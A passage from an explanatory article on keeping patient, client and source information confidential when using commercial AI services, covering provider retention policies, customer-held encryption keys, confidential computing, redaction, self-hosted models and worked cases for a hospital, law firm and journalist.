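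Three days after the launch, GitHub suspended Fable 5 in all its Copilot products, citing an announcement by Anthropic. Any customer that had spent those days building a tool on the model had to switch to something else.

Large customers eventually got different terms. In its September announcement of customer-controlled storage, Anthropic says it consulted the security chiefs of the biggest US banks, among others. It reports that adding a new company that holds their data is a lot of work for such customers, who have to notify their own clients and amend contracts. Some also have rules about who may see certain material, such as privileged legal documents, so an Anthropic reviewer should not read it. A small practice has the same duties but not the same bargaining power. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, the June retention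 rule still applies to subscribers without an enterprise plan.

### Holding the encryption keys

Several technical measures reduce how much an institution has to take on trust. The easiest to buy is an encryption key that the customer controls. Anthropic's *What are customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)?* describes the arrangement:

1. The customer creates a key in its own account with Amazon, Google or Microsoft.
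2. Anthropic uses that key to encrypt the customer's stored chats, projects and files.
3. The cloud company logs each use of the key, and the customer can read the log.

If the customer disables its encryption key, the stored copies become unreadable, including any that Anthropic failed to delete. A thief who steals only the encrypted files cannot read them. A hospital could also notice if someone used its key to open a chat that no employee was reading.

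The encryption key protects only the stored copies, and Anthropic's software can still decrypt them while the key is active. A judge who can't get the text from Anthropic can order the hospital to supply it.

### Confidential computing in use

Confidential computing protects text during processing. Since 2024, Apple has used a version of it, called Private Cloud Compute, for AI requests that an iPhone can't handle itself. In outline, Apple publishes a record of every version of the software that its servers run, and the phone asks a server to prove which version it is running with a signature from its hardware. The phone encrypts the request so that only servers running a published version can open it, and the server erases the request after answering.

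Apple also lets outside researchers inspect the software, so if it added a program that logged requests, it would have to either publish the program or have its servers cut off. This is close to a technical guarantee that staff can't read requests and that Apple doesn't retain them.

Hospitals can't run ChatGPT or Claude this way today. They can run an open-weight model on rented servers with similar protection, for instance in Microsoft's cloud, without buying hardware.

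The protection has been weaker against attackers with physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail. With less than $1,000 of equipment attached to a server's memory, they extracted the secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to prove what they are running. An attacker with those keys can make a compromised server look trustworthy. Because the attack requires physical access, it is little use to an ordinary hacker, but it is quite relevant if the threat is the cloud company itself or a government that can enter its buildings.

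### Redaction before sending

An institution can also remove identifying details before it sends text to the service. For example, software on a hospital's own computers can replace a patient's name with "Patient A", send the rest, and put the name back into the answer. Free tools such as Microsoft's Presidio can do much of this.

Such software misses some names. Suppose it finds 99% of them, and a typical incident report mentions the patient six times. The chance that at least one mention gets through is

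1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 5.9%

if the misses are independent. A hospital that sends 200 reports a year would expose a name in about 12 of them. In practice misses tend to cluster, because a program that doesn't recognize an unusual name may miss it every time. That would mean fewer exposed reports, concentrated among patients with unusual names.

Removing names also isn't enough under HIPAA. One way to de-identify a record is to remove 18 kinds of identifier, including record numbers, exact addresses and every date more precise than a year. The hospital must also not know of any way to identify the patient from what remains. The administrator's record could fail that second requirement, because she and many of her colleagues know who received ten times the prescribed dose on her ward. Redaction therefore works better alongside a contract than in place of one. It takes little effort and limits the harm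 if another safeguard fails.

### Running a model in-house

If a hospital runs a model's downloaded weights on a server that can't send data out, no provider receives its chats, even if a Chinese company developed the model. The DeepSeek database that leaked in 2025 belonged to the company's online service, which a self-hosting hospital doesn't use.

The cost depends mainly on how many people share it. A model with 671 billion parameters, the size of DeepSeek-V3.1, needs about 671 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter. That takes a server with eight high-end graphics processors. With rough figures of $320,000 for a server that lasts four years, $10,000 a year for electricity and $80,000 for half of an engineer's time, the annual cost is

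$80,000 + $10,000 + $80,000 = $170,000

A cost of $170,000 a year comes to $85 per user for a hospital group with 2,000 users, which is less than most subscriptions, but $1,700 per user for a 60-bed hospital with 100 users. The small hospital could instead run a much smaller model on a single workstation for a few thousand dollars, which would be good enough for summaries.

The best open-weight models trail the best commercial ones by some months. The difference hardly matters for a one-paragraph summary, but it might for a complicated legal question or a long software task. The in-house model also has no provider to patch it, monitor it for misuse or improve it, so the gap grows until someone installs a newer model. Fine-tuning the model on the hospital's records may let staff extract those records from it.

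### Are contracts enough?

Leben makes the best case that an AI provider's promises can be enough to keep client information confidential, by comparing chatbots with email. In 1999 the American Bar Association considered whether lawyers could send client information by unencrypted email, even though administrators at the email company could read it. It decided that they could, because law and company policy limited that access. It added that commercial mail services reserve the right to open packages, and nobody thinks this ends the sender's privacy. Lawyers already keep client files with cloud storage companies under similar contracts, so an AI provider that promises not to train on the text and limits who can read it seems no different.

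He is mostly right about the likelihood of disclosure. Stored files and email have probably leaked far more client secrets than any language model has. The comparison is weaker for the stability of the terms. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping a new copy of its business customers' messages because it had released a better product, which email companies don't usually do. A law firm that approved a tool in May because of ZDR would have had to check again in June.

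The opposite view is that some material should never leave the institution. Leben partly agrees. He accepts that enterprise-level protection or no AI at all may be the only defensible choice for classified documents, sealed information that would cause grave harm if disclosed, and files under a court order that forbids AI use. Supporters of the stricter view would rule out even an enterprise tool, because a contract can compensate for a disclosure but can't undo it. But a hospital with one IT worker may protect its files less well than a cloud company with a large security team, so keeping everything on the premises can raise the risk of a breach.

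Whether a contract is enough protection depends largely on whether money could repair the harm from a leak. If a provider leaks a company's sales forecast, damages might roughly make up for the loss, but they can't make up for exposing an informant. An institution can therefore sort its documents by the harm a leak would cause, and rely on contracts where that harm would be a financial loss it could bear.

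### The hospital's incident report

The administrator should not use her personal account for the incident report, whatever its settings. Opting out would prevent one unlikely harm, but the hospital would still have disclosed a patient's information to a company it has no agreement with.

If the hospital has a covered workspace, she can use it, but she should replace the patient's name, the record number and the exact date, which the board doesn't need in a summary. She should ask only for the summary. She should take questions such as whether the ward could have prevented the error to the hospital's lawyer, because the patient's lawyers could later obtain the chat. If the hospital has no approved tool, she should write the paragraph herself, which takes perhaps ten minutes for a 400-word report.

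If a hospital employee has already pasted patient information into her own account, she should tell the hospital's privacy officer before deleting anything, in case a dispute is already likely. HIPAA presumes that an unauthorized disclosure is a breach unless the hospital can show a low probability that the information was compromised. The hospital has to consider how sensitive the information was, who received it, whether anyone viewed it, and what has been done to limit the damage. Its argument would be weaker if she had allowed training on her chats, so the opt-out has some value even though it didn't make the disclosure lawful.

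### The law firm's draft defense

When a patient sues a hospital, the hospital's law firm may want to use a language model to help draft the defense. The draft would reveal the firm's strategy, and the supporting files would contain many medical records.

The firm can do this under a business contract. Lawyers' own prompts have the strongest claim to protection in court, and sharing them with a provider that isn't the opposing party doesn't ordinarily end that protection. Because the firm handles patient information on the hospital's behalf, it needs its own health privacy agreement with the provider. It can't rely on the hospital's, since Anthropic's agreement, for example, covers only the organization that accepted it.

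Leben suggests that the lawyer open a separate project for the medical records, upload only those needed, have the model write summaries with invented names, move only the summaries into the main workspace, and then delete the temporary project. Before uploading anything, the firm should tell the hospital specifically what it plans to do and check whether any protective order forbids uploading the patient's documents. A lawyer practicing alone should buy a small business workspace instead of relying on the opt-out in a personal account. Even on Leben's reading of the rules, a draft defense is among the more sensitive documents in her files, and the workspace costs little.

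A law firm whose client is suing OpenAI should use another company's model or its own. The prompts would probably stay protected, but the firm has no reason to store them with the opponent.

### The journalist's source

A reporter wants a timeline made from 30 pages of notes on her meetings with a nurse who says the hospital hid earlier overdoses. The nurse could lose his job if anyone identified him.

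The reporter's main risk is a legal demand that she never hears about. If she used a personal account, investigators could take a warrant to the provider, and a judge could forbid the provider to tell her. A newspaper's business workspace would store the notes too. Zero data retention (ZDR) would leave no text if the provider kept its promise, but the provider would still have metadata showing when she used the service. Redaction would do little, because the shifts, wards and conversations in the notes point to one person even without his name.

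She should use a small model on a laptop that she keeps offline, or make the timeline by hand. Then there is only one set of notes, and anyone who wants it has to get it from her, which someone might try to do. In 2025 the US Justice Department withdrew a policy that had largely kept prosecutors from seizing reporters' records in leak investigations, and in January 2026 FBI agents searched a *Washington Post* reporter's home and took her devices. So the laptop needs an encrypted disk and a strong password, and the nurse's name shouldn't be on it.
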